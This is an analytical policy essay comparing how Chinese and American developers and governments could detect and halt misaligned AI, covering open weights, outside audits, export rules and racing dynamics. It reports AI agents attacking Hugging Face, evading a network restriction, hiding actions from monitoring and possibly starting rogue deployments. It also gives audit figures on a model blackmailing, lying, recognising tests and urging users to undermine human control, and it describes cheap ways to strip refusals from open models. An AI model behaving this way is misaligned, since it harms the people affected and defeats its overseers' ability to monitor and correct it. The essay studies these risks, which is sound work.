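The cases do show that agents can take serious unauthorised actions under both Chinese and Western governance. They also weaken one reading of Xu's remark, that only the most advanced systems have this problem. ROME misbehaved seriously even though it was a relatively small model, well below the best of its time. It solved 57.4 percent of the software tasks in SWE-bench Verified, according to its developers, while GLM-5.2 solved 75.3 percent half a year later.

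The damage an agent can do depends largely on its ability. Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* argues that, with a better harness (the software that gives a model its tools and directs its work), "lots of models could have done the same thing" as OpenAI's agents. One of its examples is the Czech company Aisle, which used a smaller, cheaper model and a more sophisticated harness to reproduce the results of Anthropic's Mythos in finding software flaws.

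That example supports only part of the claim, because finding a flaw is an early step in an attack. UK AISI and CAISI found Kimi K3 significantly weaker than the newest American models at turning flaws into working attacks. A better harness might narrow the gap, but nobody has shown that one would close it.

If a 30-billion-parameter model can misbehave as ROME did, hundreds of developers could encounter the same problem, including many without a security team. ROME's team trained it on the servers of a large cloud company that was monitoring network traffic. A small developer using its own machines, in any country, might have noticed only that training was running slowly.

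## What outsiders can see, test and correct

Outsiders can see more of how the leading American labs develop their models, but they can examine finished Chinese models more freely because most Chinese developers publish the weights. Outsiders can learn little from published weights about a model's training, when ROME misbehaved, or its testing, when OpenAI's agents did. Anyone with the weights can look for faults that the developer missed, but nobody can recall the copies once they are released.

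### Evaluators and internal models

The table compares OpenAI with Z.ai, which the Future of Life Institute considers more open than its Chinese peers. The comparison therefore probably overstates how open Chinese labs generally are.

| Kind of access | OpenAI | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators before release | Several, including Apollo Research | None publicly known |
| Outside review of internal models | METR, in early 2026 | None publicly known |
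| Staff who can speak out | Published policy, some legal protection, former staff who have gone public | No clear channel |
| Legal power to demand records | European Commission; California receives regular risk summaries | Chinese regulators, for public services |

OpenAI leads the institute's index in risk assessment, partly because it uses a wider range of outside testers. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Z.ai reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights in August 2026, and warned organisations about flaws in their systems. This was a sensible precaution against misuse, but it did not let outsiders look for misalignment.

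The deepest outside review so far took place in the United States. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their most capable internal models, the raw text of those models' reasoning, and private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not make it highly robust against attempts to find and stop it. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, so the warning was well founded, but it did not prevent the attack.

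METR depended on the companies' goodwill. Any of them could withdraw without public notice before approving the use of its private information, so readers can't know whether a fifth company started and left. The companies could also remove private details, and METR mentioned a removal only if it thought the missing information was highly relevant to the risk. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly supported nor central, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. But the companies could not veto the public report, which METR considers an improvement on earlier arrangements.

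No Chinese developer is publicly known to have opened its internal models in this way. The nearest equivalent is the testing programme of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government think tank. In July 2025, CAICT published ratings of nine models from Alibaba, four from Z.ai and two from DeepSeek. It rated two high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". But CAICT anonymised most of its results, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) in ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI. Readers who can't match a result to a model can't use it to avoid dangerous models or press developers to fix them.

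METR also kept company comparisons out of its report, so the main difference is what each organization studied rather than anonymity. METR studied models that outsiders had never seen and asked whether those models might act against their developers. CAICT's ratings appear to cover the security of coding models, and CAICT may have needed no special access, because all three companies publish weights. Companies register to take part in the 2026 round. CAICT could still give the names to officials privately, and the government would then know more than the public.

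China's regulation of frontier AI does not require regular red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model fail), according to Zhang Linghan, a Chinese law professor who helped shape the country's AI rules. Zhang, cited in ChinAI, says it relies mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government."

### Staff who speak out and records officials can demand

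Employees of American AI companies have exposed some of what those companies wanted to keep private. In 2024, former OpenAI staff revealed that the company had pressed departing employees to promise never to criticise it by threatening to take back shares they had earned. OpenAI dropped the demand after the press reported it. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then published an open letter asking for the right to warn the public about AI risks.

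California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. An engineer in another role who discovers a problem must rely on more general laws for protection. Company culture can also undermine a good policy. The Future of Life Institute rated Meta's whistleblowing policy as reasonable but criticised the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways.

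The institute found no clear whistleblowing channel at Z.ai. A worried Chinese engineer can still go to the government. In 2019, the State Council told regulators to reward and protect insiders who report serious violations and major hazards. That might work well for a fault that officials want fixed. Going public is more dangerous. Police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about the new coronavirus. Chinese officials might therefore learn about a dangerous model from insiders without foreign governments or other labs finding out.

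The countries differ less on official records. Under China's Interim Measures on generative AI, regulators can require the provider of a public service to explain its training data and algorithms and to give technical assistance. The European Commission has a similar power to demand documents about a model with systemic risk. But the Chinese power doesn't cover models used only internally, and nothing requires Chinese regulators to publish what they learn. American courts can order a company to hand over documents in a lawsuit, and some of those documents later become public.

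Foreign officials are unlikely to get the same records from China. The country's Data Security Law forbids organisations there from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. So a Chinese company that wanted to cooperate with a foreign investigation might be unable to.

### What Moonshot lost control of when it released Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in two steps, which shows what changes when a developer publishes weights. On July 16, 2026, it made the model available through its own service. Within days, demand exhausted its computing capacity and Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Until it published the weights on July 27, Moonshot could still change the model, filter its answers or switch it off for everyone. After that, other companies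 could run K3 themselves.

Outside evaluators tested K3 in the 11 days in between. On July 23, UK AISI and CAISI reported that its safeguards had not stopped it from attempting offensive hacking. They could run only selected evaluations because of how Moonshot hosted the model. Moonshot kept to its schedule, and no rule required it to wait for a fuller test.

After July 27, Moonshot could no longer withdraw K3. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* points out that taking down published weights has no practical effect, because copies remain online. Moonshot also can't see how people use K3 on other machines, so it might never learn that a copy had deceived its operator.

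A misaligned copy is also hard to repair. In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model flatter users excessively, and within days OpenAI restored the earlier version for everyone. Moonshot could publish a corrected K3, but each operator would have to install it. Some operators would not learn of the correction, and others might prefer the faulty version because it did their work better.

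People can also train away a published model's safeguards. In 2023, Simon Lermen and colleagues removed most refusals from the largest chat version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. Removing refusals mainly creates a risk of misuse, but further training can also make a model less honest or less willing to accept correction, and the person doing the training may not notice.

For loss of control, the biggest change is that an open-weight model doesn't need to steal its own weights. To run outside its company, a closed model would have to copy its weights past the company's security. An agent running on K3 would only have to download them and find a big enough computer. The computer is still a constraint, because at about four bits for each of its 2.8 trillion parameters, K3 takes up at least 1.4 terabytes and needs 18 or more processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Smaller open models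 fit on much cheaper hardware.

### What testers learned from the weights

Once K3's weights were public, nobody needed Moonshot's permission to test it. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes UK AISI's plan to give K3 the same cyber tests as earlier open models when the weights came out. To measure a closed model's full ability, evaluators depend on the developer to switch off its filters.

Ajay Agarwal's *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (2026), published on August 10, shows how much a filter can hide. It compared K3 on Moonshot's service with the official weights on another company's servers. The results are in percent.

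| Measure | Moonshot's service | Weights on another host |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmailed someone in a simulated company | 4 | 22–26 |
| Answered honestly under pressure (MASK) | 94 | 51 |
| Refused harmless requests | 70 | 4 |
| Refused harmful requests | 98 | 86.5 |
| Tried to persuade users to undermine human control | 7 | 95 |

Moonshot's filter returned empty answers to most of the harmless requests, so a tester with access only to Moonshot's service would have concluded that K3 was far too cautious. The other differences are harder to explain because Agarwal left the model's reasoning on in Moonshot's service but turned it off on the other host. Either the reasoning or the filter could have made K3 look better in Moonshot's service. The audit is also self-published and has one author, and Moonshot had not replied when it came out. But Agarwal published most of the logs, so others can check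 much of the work.

The audit also found that K3 often identified scenarios as tests, a problem that access to weights does not solve. By Agarwal's own count, K3's output did so in all 100 blackmail runs on Moonshot's service and named Anthropic's published experiment in 42 of them. The 4 percent blackmail rate is therefore weak evidence about what K3 would do in a real company. But recognising a test did not guarantee good behaviour. On the other host, K3's output identified the test in 91 percent of blackmail runs, and K3 still blackmailed in about a quarter.

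Researchers with the weights can also study a model's internal workings. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues examined 13 open chat models and found that a single pattern of internal activity largely controlled whether each model refused a request. Outsiders could not have discovered this in a closed model. The finding helps explain how safety training works, and it also provides an inexpensive way to switch refusals off.

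But published weights are only the end product of training. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that Chinese developers still keep their training data and code private. A researcher might find that K3 lies in some situation but be unable to trace which stage of training caused this.

A rough calculation shows when the gains could outweigh the losses. Suppose a model has a dangerous fault. If the model stays closed, the developer finds the fault with probability f(closed) and repairs every copy. If the weights are public, someone finds it with probability f(open), but a share u of copies never gets the repair. Publishing then leaves fewer faulty copies on average if

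**f(open) × (1 − u) > f(closed)**

With invented values of 80 percent for f(open) and 30 percent for u, the left side is 56 percent. Publishing would help if the developer had a 30 percent chance of finding the fault alone, and hurt if it had a 70 percent chance. Outside scrutiny therefore helps most when a developer does little testing itself, which is more true of the leading Chinese companies than of Anthropic or OpenAI.

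That reasoning works only for faults that do limited damage in each copy, such as dishonest answers. If a system could cause a catastrophe from one machine, a single unrepaired copy would be enough. Open release may therefore lower the risk from today's Chinese models but raise it sharply once a model can escape and survive on its own.

### Whose risk a modified model is

Many models have more than one maker, and the origin is not always obvious. In March 2026, the Japanese company Rakuten launched Rakuten AI 3.0, partly funded by the government, as Japan's largest model. People who inspected its configuration files found that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek-V3, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. Singapore's flagship Sea-Lion is built on Qwen. American companies rely on Chinese models too. In a statement translated by CSET,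 China's Commerce Ministry says nearly 200 American startups asked Washington not to cut off their access.

Suppose an American company trains K3 further and uses it as an agent to handle customers' accounts, and the agent starts hiding its mistakes. As with any altered open model, Moonshot is responsible for the original weights, and the American company is responsible for its changes and for how it runs the agent. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face told Hall, "Safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model."

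A company that trains Moonshot's K3 further can often tell whether a fault came from Moonshot or from its own training, because the original weights are still available. It can give the unmodified K3 the same tools and tasks. If that model also hides mistakes, the fault probably came from Moonshot. If it doesn't, the company's own training is the more likely cause.

Current law leaves part of this responsibility unassigned. Under European Commission guidelines from 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model generally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training computation. California's duties for frontier developers apply above 10²⁶ operations, counting the original training and later modification together. ChinaTalk reports that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. An American company could therefore adapt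 a leading Chinese model with an ordinary amount of training and avoid these duties in both places, though it could still be sued for damage the model causes.

Western developers create the same problem when they publish weights, as Meta, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have done. In 2024, researchers linked to the Chinese army adapted Meta's Llama for military use, and Meta could do little about it. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in 2025, it trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and found that this version stayed below its High capability threshold. Chinese developers could run the same test before releasing a model, and a similar one for misalignment that checks how easily further training makes the model deceptive.

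A Just Security article arguing for restrictions on Chinese models acknowledges that open weights reduce some of the danger, because Americans can inspect the models and run them entirely on American hardware. That protects users from a foreign company watching or changing the service, but not from a harmful aim in the model that nobody has found.

### How Chinese policy on open release is shifting

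TC260's Framework 2.0 of September 2025 was the first authoritative Chinese document to discuss the risks of open weights, according to Sheehan and Singer. It warned that defects in a base model could spread to everything people build on it. An unintended aim could spread the same way as a security flaw. The only remedy it proposed was stronger assessment of how flaws spread.

By mid-2026, different parts of the Chinese government were sending different signals about open-source AI. At the World AI Conference in July, Xi Jinping told his audience to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", but The Wire China (2026) reports that he also warned about how AI was advancing. The planning ministry linked open-source sharing to compliance systems, and the standards body began drafting rules for releasing and reusing open models. According to a Reuters report that Transpacifica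 analyses, the Commerce Ministry had discussed limits on foreign access with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai.

On October 16, the Commerce Ministry and the science ministry published a draft that would require a licence to export the weights of a model that meets any of three conditions:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations;
- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the global top ten on some measure of performance.

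No released Chinese model is thought to meet the first condition, but K3 and three others meet the second. ChinaTalk lists safety among the measures that count for the third, so a model could need a licence because it is unusually safe.

The draft exempts technology that is already public, including K3. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) adds that future open releases might qualify for automatic authorisation, so the effect could be small. Companies must already register covered exports while the draft is pending. On December 3, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the catalogue changes as a proposal. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the draft as a demonstration that Beijing can shut off the supply rather than a decision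 to do so.

Some companies have already become more cautious. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in November without publishing its weights, though The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* says smaller versions will follow. By April, Alibaba had also kept an earlier flagship closed, apparently for business reasons. Tencent reduced the hacking ability of Hy4 before release, and Moonshot did the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

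ChinaTalk attributes the draft rules to concern about intellectual property and state security, not misalignment. The rules could still affect misalignment risk. A model with less hacking skill is less able to escape, whatever its aims. But if the strongest Chinese models stay closed, foreign researchers will lose their best way to study them. Under the draft, foreigners could still use a restricted model through its developer's service, but running it on servers abroad would require a licence.

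### What works without the developer's consent

Anyone with an account can give a model questions and tasks without seeing its weights, and this black-box testing would still work on Qwen4-Max. Its main weakness, as the K3 audit shows, is that the tester may be measuring a filter. The provider can also revoke the tester's access, as OpenAI did after Agarwal put biology questions to one of its models for comparison during the audit. Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Hall that academics who study offensive hacking find it hard to get special access to closed models.

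Evaluators can test a model more thoroughly when they can download its weights. If they suspect that it is hiding an ability, they can train it on a few good examples of the task and see whether its performance jumps. They can also compare its internal activity when it lies and when it tells the truth. They should keep some test scenarios private, because K3 readily recognised a published one. Outsiders cannot run these tests on a model that a Chinese company is still developing, and a danger that appears during training could cause harm before the company releases the weights.

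Companies that host open models can monitor how they are used. Few customers can afford the hardware for K3, so many will rent access from a host, which can log an agent's actions and cut it off. Alibaba Cloud's firewall caught ROME in a similar way. An American host of K3 could look for agents that copy themselves, scan other networks or open unexplained outside connections, and could share the warning signs with other hosts. Hosts can't monitor people who run a model privately, but security companies can sometimes find those cases by investigating attacks on their victims, as CrowdStrike did when it traced attacks in 14 countries to hackers using a DeepSeek model.

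Safety researchers can also improve Chinese testing without access to Chinese models. Shanghai AI Lab has used MASK, which Americans developed, and UK AISI gives away its Inspect testing software. Senior Western and Chinese scientists have met in the International Dialogues on AI Safety since 2023. At their 2024 meeting in Beijing, they agreed that no AI should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, but their agreement doesn't bind companies. A published method for detecting deception is more immediately useful, because a lab in Hangzhou can run it on an unreleased model and fix what it finds without disclosing anything to a competitor or foreign government.

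## Whether governments would stop a dangerous project

To stop a dangerous AI project, a government needs the power to order a halt, the knowledge that one is necessary, and the will to accept the consequences, which may include falling behind a rival. China's government clearly has the power but might not learn of the danger in time. The US government is more likely to learn of it, but its legal power is uncertain, and the president has spoken against slowing AI development. Neither government is publicly known to have halted a project because it feared losing control of the AI itself.

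### Why a one-party state might act sooner

The case for early Chinese action draws heavily on a 2025 interview with Victor Shih, an expert on Chinese politics, by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Shih cited a Davos speech in which Ding Xuexiang, the vice premier responsible for cybersecurity, said that China could not go all out on AI without knowing what the brakes were. Shih thinks party leaders fear that someone at home or abroad will use AI to take power from them, so they care as much about the brakes as about the AI. He expects them to place people in government agencies and companies who can stop an AI system. He is "all but certain" that DeepSeek already has such a person or team, because every major Chinese internet company does.

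The June 2026 LessWrong essay that builds on the interview applies this to misalignment. Its author argues that a party obsessed with holding power should see a superhuman AI as something like an invading force, so people who think worse of the party's motives should be more confident that it would stop a rogue system. The author contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which the US government acts only after a whistleblower leaks a memo about misalignment.

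The party's fear of AI seems real, but it is mostly about what people might do with it. When Patel asked what would make officials shut it down, Shih's example was an AI that spread material about Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, faster than censors could control it. A misaligned agent could copy itself to other servers without producing anything the censors would object to. Shih also expects the state to spend heavily on AI and help DeepSeek obtain chips, so officials who mistrust the technology also badly want it to succeed.

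Having people inside the companies would help a government stop a dangerous project only if they monitored models in development. Shih infers that DeepSeek has such a team from what internet companies do, and the main political problem for those companies is what the public sees. A team that can take a chatbot offline may know nothing about an experimental model still in training.

There is much better evidence that the Chinese government has the power to order a halt. In November 2020, regulators stopped a share sale of more than $34 billion by the financial company Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin. Its founder, Jack Ma, had just criticised them in public. In July 2021, they removed the ride-hailing company Didi from app stores days after it listed in New York. The same month, the government banned for-profit tutoring in core school subjects, which wiped out most of a large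 industry.

The Chinese government was evidently willing to destroy a lot of private wealth for political ends. But closing tutoring companies gave no foreign rival a strategic advantage, so these cases are weaker evidence about whether Beijing would stop its best AI lab.

China's rejection of Nvidia's H200, an advanced AI chip, is a closer test of that willingness. Chinese labs are short of chips, but China turned the H200 away after Washington had lifted its ban on selling it there. The LessWrong essay takes this, along with court rulings that protect workers from being replaced by AI, as a sign that China will slow AI development for the sake of other priorities. That is a fair inference, but the priorities in these cases were self-reliance in chips and social stability. China might not accept the same delay because a safety researcher is worried.

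### Why it might act later

The opposing argument is that the warning would never reach anyone with the power to act. The LessWrong essay suggests that an official placed in a lab would probably ignore a fault or accept a superficial fix, because nobody wants to be the troublemaker who slowed the country down. A worried engineer would have to warn the party instead of the public, and would depend on the party both listening and understanding the problem.

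Shih gives mixed evidence on whether the officials listening would have good judgement. He says some officials win Xi Jinping's trust despite poor judgement, perhaps because they depend on him. His example is He Lifeng, whom he blames for an enormous property bubble in Tianjin. Shih rates Ding much higher, as one of the best people in the leadership to oversee AI.

People who expect China to act late often cite Chernobyl. In 1983, Soviet engineers noticed that inserting the control rods in Chernobyl's type of reactor could briefly raise its power instead of lowering it. The operators at Chernobyl did not know how dangerous this was when they pressed the shutdown button in April 1986. After the explosion, officials waited about 36 hours to evacuate the nearest town. They announced the accident only after a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation.

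The failure to tell Chernobyl's operators about a known flaw in the reactor's design is a good parallel for AI. If a Chinese lab hid a model's misbehaviour in training, other labs and the officials who approve the lab's products could be as ignorant as those operators were. Sweden's detection of the radiation is a weaker parallel, because an AI system running quietly on rented servers emits nothing similar for other countries to detect. They might notice the system only when it attacked something.

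The early handling of COVID-19 is a better guide to present-day China. On January 20, 2020, officials acknowledged that the virus might spread between people, and three days later the government sealed off Wuhan, a city of 11 million. It already had the power and the will to act, and once the leadership accepted the facts, it moved faster than most democracies would have. But a system with few ways to correct its leaders can be slow to end a policy as well as to start one. China kept its strict controls until December 2022, well after most countries had dropped theirs, and gave them up only after street protests.

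The Chinese government could learn of a dangerous AI project more easily than of an epidemic. Only a few companies could build a frontier model, and they are in major cities, where national regulators watch them. In Wuhan, news of the outbreak had to come through local officials with careers to protect. But an official might not recognise deception in a training log, whereas doctors could recognise pneumonia.

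The gene-editing scandal of 2018 may be the closest Chinese precedent, because it involved a scientist doing dangerous work that the government had not noticed. The scientist, He Jiankui, altered the genes of human embryos, and twin girls were born. The state acted decisively after foreign journalists revealed the project that November, but too late to prevent the births. The science ministry ordered him to stop within days, and a court later sentenced him to three years in prison.

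Open societies also let known dangers continue. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the flight-control software. The FAA let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, bringing the death toll to 346. China grounded the plane the next day, and the United States followed two days later.

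The FAA had the power to act and much of the knowledge it needed, but it gave a leading American manufacturer the benefit of the doubt. An AI regulator could easily do the same for OpenAI. China grounded a foreign company's aircraft, which is easier than grounding a domestic company's. The openness of the American system helped afterwards, when Congress obtained and published the FAA's estimate.

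The Manhattan Project was an exception to that openness, as a commenter on *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* concedes. If the US government took over frontier AI as a military secret, the press and courts would find out much less.

### What the United States has stopped

The US government has shown that it can switch off a leading AI product within hours. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later, the government ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone to comply, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

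The order was a response to fears of misuse. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) quotes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia could deploy the models. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It said the method had exposed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

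Lutnick relied on a 2018 export-control law that the department had never used in this way. Experts doubted that it applied, because Anthropic's customers use the models over the internet and export rules do not generally cover remote access. The administration had also put Anthropic on a national security blacklist earlier that year, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

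MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models* quotes Brad Carson, who leads the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation. He thinks the government must be able to block a model in extraordinary situations, but that the order to suspend Anthropic's models did not follow "a clear, rules-based process." Anthropic also wants a statute that gives the government the power to block unsafe models. Without such a statute, a company ordered to suspend a truly dangerous model might challenge the order in court or dismiss it as a political attack.

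The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. The department can reimpose the restrictions.

The same month, President Trump set up a voluntary scheme under which developers offer their most advanced models to the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. These steps should help officials learn more about a model before the public gets it, but not while its developer is still training it.

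Trump has rejected any general slowdown. In late September, he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes," the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). His administration may still stop a particular model, especially if foreign spies could use it, but it would probably be harder to persuade officials to delay the leading American project on the grounds that its developers do not understand the model's aims.

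### Companies that stopped themselves

When American AI agents misbehaved in the summer of 2026, companies made the decisions to stop. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI cut off research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then restored them one by one under tighter controls. It also paused some frontier training, including work on its Astra model, for two weeks. According to its account of Astra's development, it held back some larger runs until August 28.

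OpenAI also delayed Astra's release because of the model's hacking ability. A White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration of the delay, so the government learned of the decision because OpenAI chose to share it.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes similar steps that August. The company halted outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

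OpenAI stopped training again in September, after an agent in training got around a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot. According to *OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练 安全问题引发关注* (2026), a Chinese news report, an alarm went off within 15 minutes, and a human reviewer acknowledged it about three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but did not, so staff shut it down by hand after about two and a half hours. OpenAI suspended all work that let its most capable models use tools, and abandoned the training of the model involved.

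OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on October 1, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It had first had teams of agents try to break out of the new restrictions, and had fixed the flaws they found. Earlier in the year, a separate review by the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

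These pauses are the best evidence that anyone is willing to stop over misalignment, since OpenAI gave up valuable training time because its agents were acting against its wishes. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites experts who put the computing cost of investigating the Hugging Face attack alone at $4 million to $15 million. But the pauses were short. Two weeks is about a fifteenth of a seven-month lead over China, and OpenAI alone decided when it was safe to resume. Nobody knows whether it would stop for a year if the problem took that long to fix.

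### What China has stopped

China responded quickly and publicly to the OpenClaw agent program, but its measures fell well short of a general ban. After the first official warnings, the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" cautioning that the program could spread misinformation. AI Safety in China reports that the manual's title drew more than a million views on the social network RedNote. An industry alliance began testing the security of the cloud services that host such agents.

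Chinese officials publicised this danger widely, which counts against the claim that they always hide technological dangers. But it was easy to admit, because it came from how millions of people were using a popular program, and no official or national champion was to blame. Officials are more tempted to hide a problem that a favoured Chinese lab has caused.

China's Commerce Ministry drafted export controls in October 2026 that come closer to restricting frontier models. A ministry spokesperson quoted in The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) says the controls would help to "ensure that AI remains under human control". But they would apply only to exports, so companies could keep building larger models at home. Alibaba said in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, at least two and a half times the size at which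 the controls could apply.

Ding and Anderson link the draft controls to Chinese companies' recent decisions to reduce their models' hacking skills. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in November that models would soon reach a threshold "where it's actually possible to do harm". These companies were limiting misuse. OpenAI paused training because its own agents misbehaved, but none of these companies is publicly known to have done the same.

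No Chinese order to halt a model over loss of control is publicly known either. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because a regulator could give the order privately. Chinese labs also may not yet have had an incident serious enough to require one.

Rao (2026) reports in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* that the Chinese government warns of threats to its stability from AI but dismisses American calls to slow down. An analyst quoted in The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) says China is "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. The government might still stop a domestic project that frightened its leaders, but its rejection of foreign calls for a general slowdown suggests that the danger would have to look concrete.

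Some influential Chinese scientists have been more open to slowing down. Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in work on models more powerful than GPT-4. By 2025, he preferred speeding up defences to slowing down, according to the essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* Experts in China seldom contradict party guidelines in public, according to the essay. They have more freedom on questions that the leadership has not settled, so Huang's public statements probably reflect his views to some extent.

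### Power, knowledge and will

A halt fails if any one of the three conditions is missing. If k is the chance that a government learns of the danger in time, w the chance that it then decides to act, and p the chance that its order works, then

**chance of a successful halt = k × w × p**

Suppose, with invented numbers, that China has a 30 percent chance of finding out about a dangerous project, a 60 percent chance of being willing to stop it once it knows, and a 90 percent chance of succeeding if it tries. Suppose the same chances for the United States are 60, 30 and 70 percent. China would then stop about 16 percent of dangerous projects (0.3 × 0.6 × 0.9) and the United States about 13 percent, so the two would be nearly equally unreliable, though for different reasons. China's figure would rise only to 18 percent if its attempts always succeeded, but to 32 percent if its chance of finding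 out doubled. The US figure would rise to 25 percent if its chance of being willing to act doubled.

China's greatest weakness is probably that its government lacks the knowledge to recognize a dangerous project. Chinese officials are closer to their companies than American officials are, but they mostly look for forbidden content, and an engineer whose warning they ignore has no safe way to go public. The officials Shih describes as having their feet on the brake would be far more useful if labs had to send them the results of loss-of-control tests and they knew how to interpret those results.

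The United States is better placed to find out about a dangerous project because it has outside evaluators, reporters and employees who speak up. But its federal government still depends heavily on information that companies volunteer. It has no clear legal power to stop training, and under Trump it seems unwilling to slow the leading labs over misalignment. The companies have partly made up for this themselves, but only for a few weeks at a time.

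The Chinese government's willingness to stop a dangerous project is harder to judge. The leadership has accepted large economic losses to keep control, so it would plausibly halt an AI project it believed was escaping control. But it has never publicly had to choose between keeping control and catching up with the United States.

Both governments are limited by how fast they can respond. If OpenAI needed hours to stop one training run even though its alarm worked and staff were on duty, an official who heard the next morning that an AI had escaped might well be too late to contain it.

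## How racing links the two risks

Nobody can estimate the risks from Western and Chinese developers separately, because each side takes more risk when it expects the other to. Part of the danger from a Chinese or American system may therefore come from competition between the two countries.

Invented numbers show how this fear feeds on itself. Suppose each side would cut two months of safety testing for its own commercial reasons, plus half of whatever it expects the other to cut. If each side cuts x months, then

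**x = 2 + 0.5x, so x = 4**

Each side cuts twice as much as it would without a rival. If the American side would cut only one month without a rival, its total cut would fall to about 2.7 months and the Chinese cut to about 3.3 months.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) studied a related effect in a game played by anonymous pairs, with each player representing a company in a technology race. Players could develop their technology safely or unsafely over at least five rounds, and ten on average, and the player with the most development steps at the end won. The study concluded that falling behind led players to develop unsafely. Strangers in a short game are a poor stand-in for companies with engineers and regulators, but if the effect carries over, a larger American lead could make Chinese labs less careful.

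### Amodei's case for slowing down and staying ahead

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026 because it now helps to build its successors. The second is that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He worries that in 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

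Pacing, as Amodei uses the word, doesn't mean halting training. Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. He proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- Every frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its own employees. Anthropic has committed to this on its own.
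- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

In a passage that Qian quotes, Amodei says that if democracies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects that have not slowed will overtake them. He therefore wants the lead to be "as large as possible, to give us the breathing room we need".

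Amodei thinks an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. But the measured lead is only about six or seven months, so his own rule would allow a quarter to a half of that time. This helps explain why he wants to slow down and widen the lead at the same time.

Dario Amodei's second essay proposes principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

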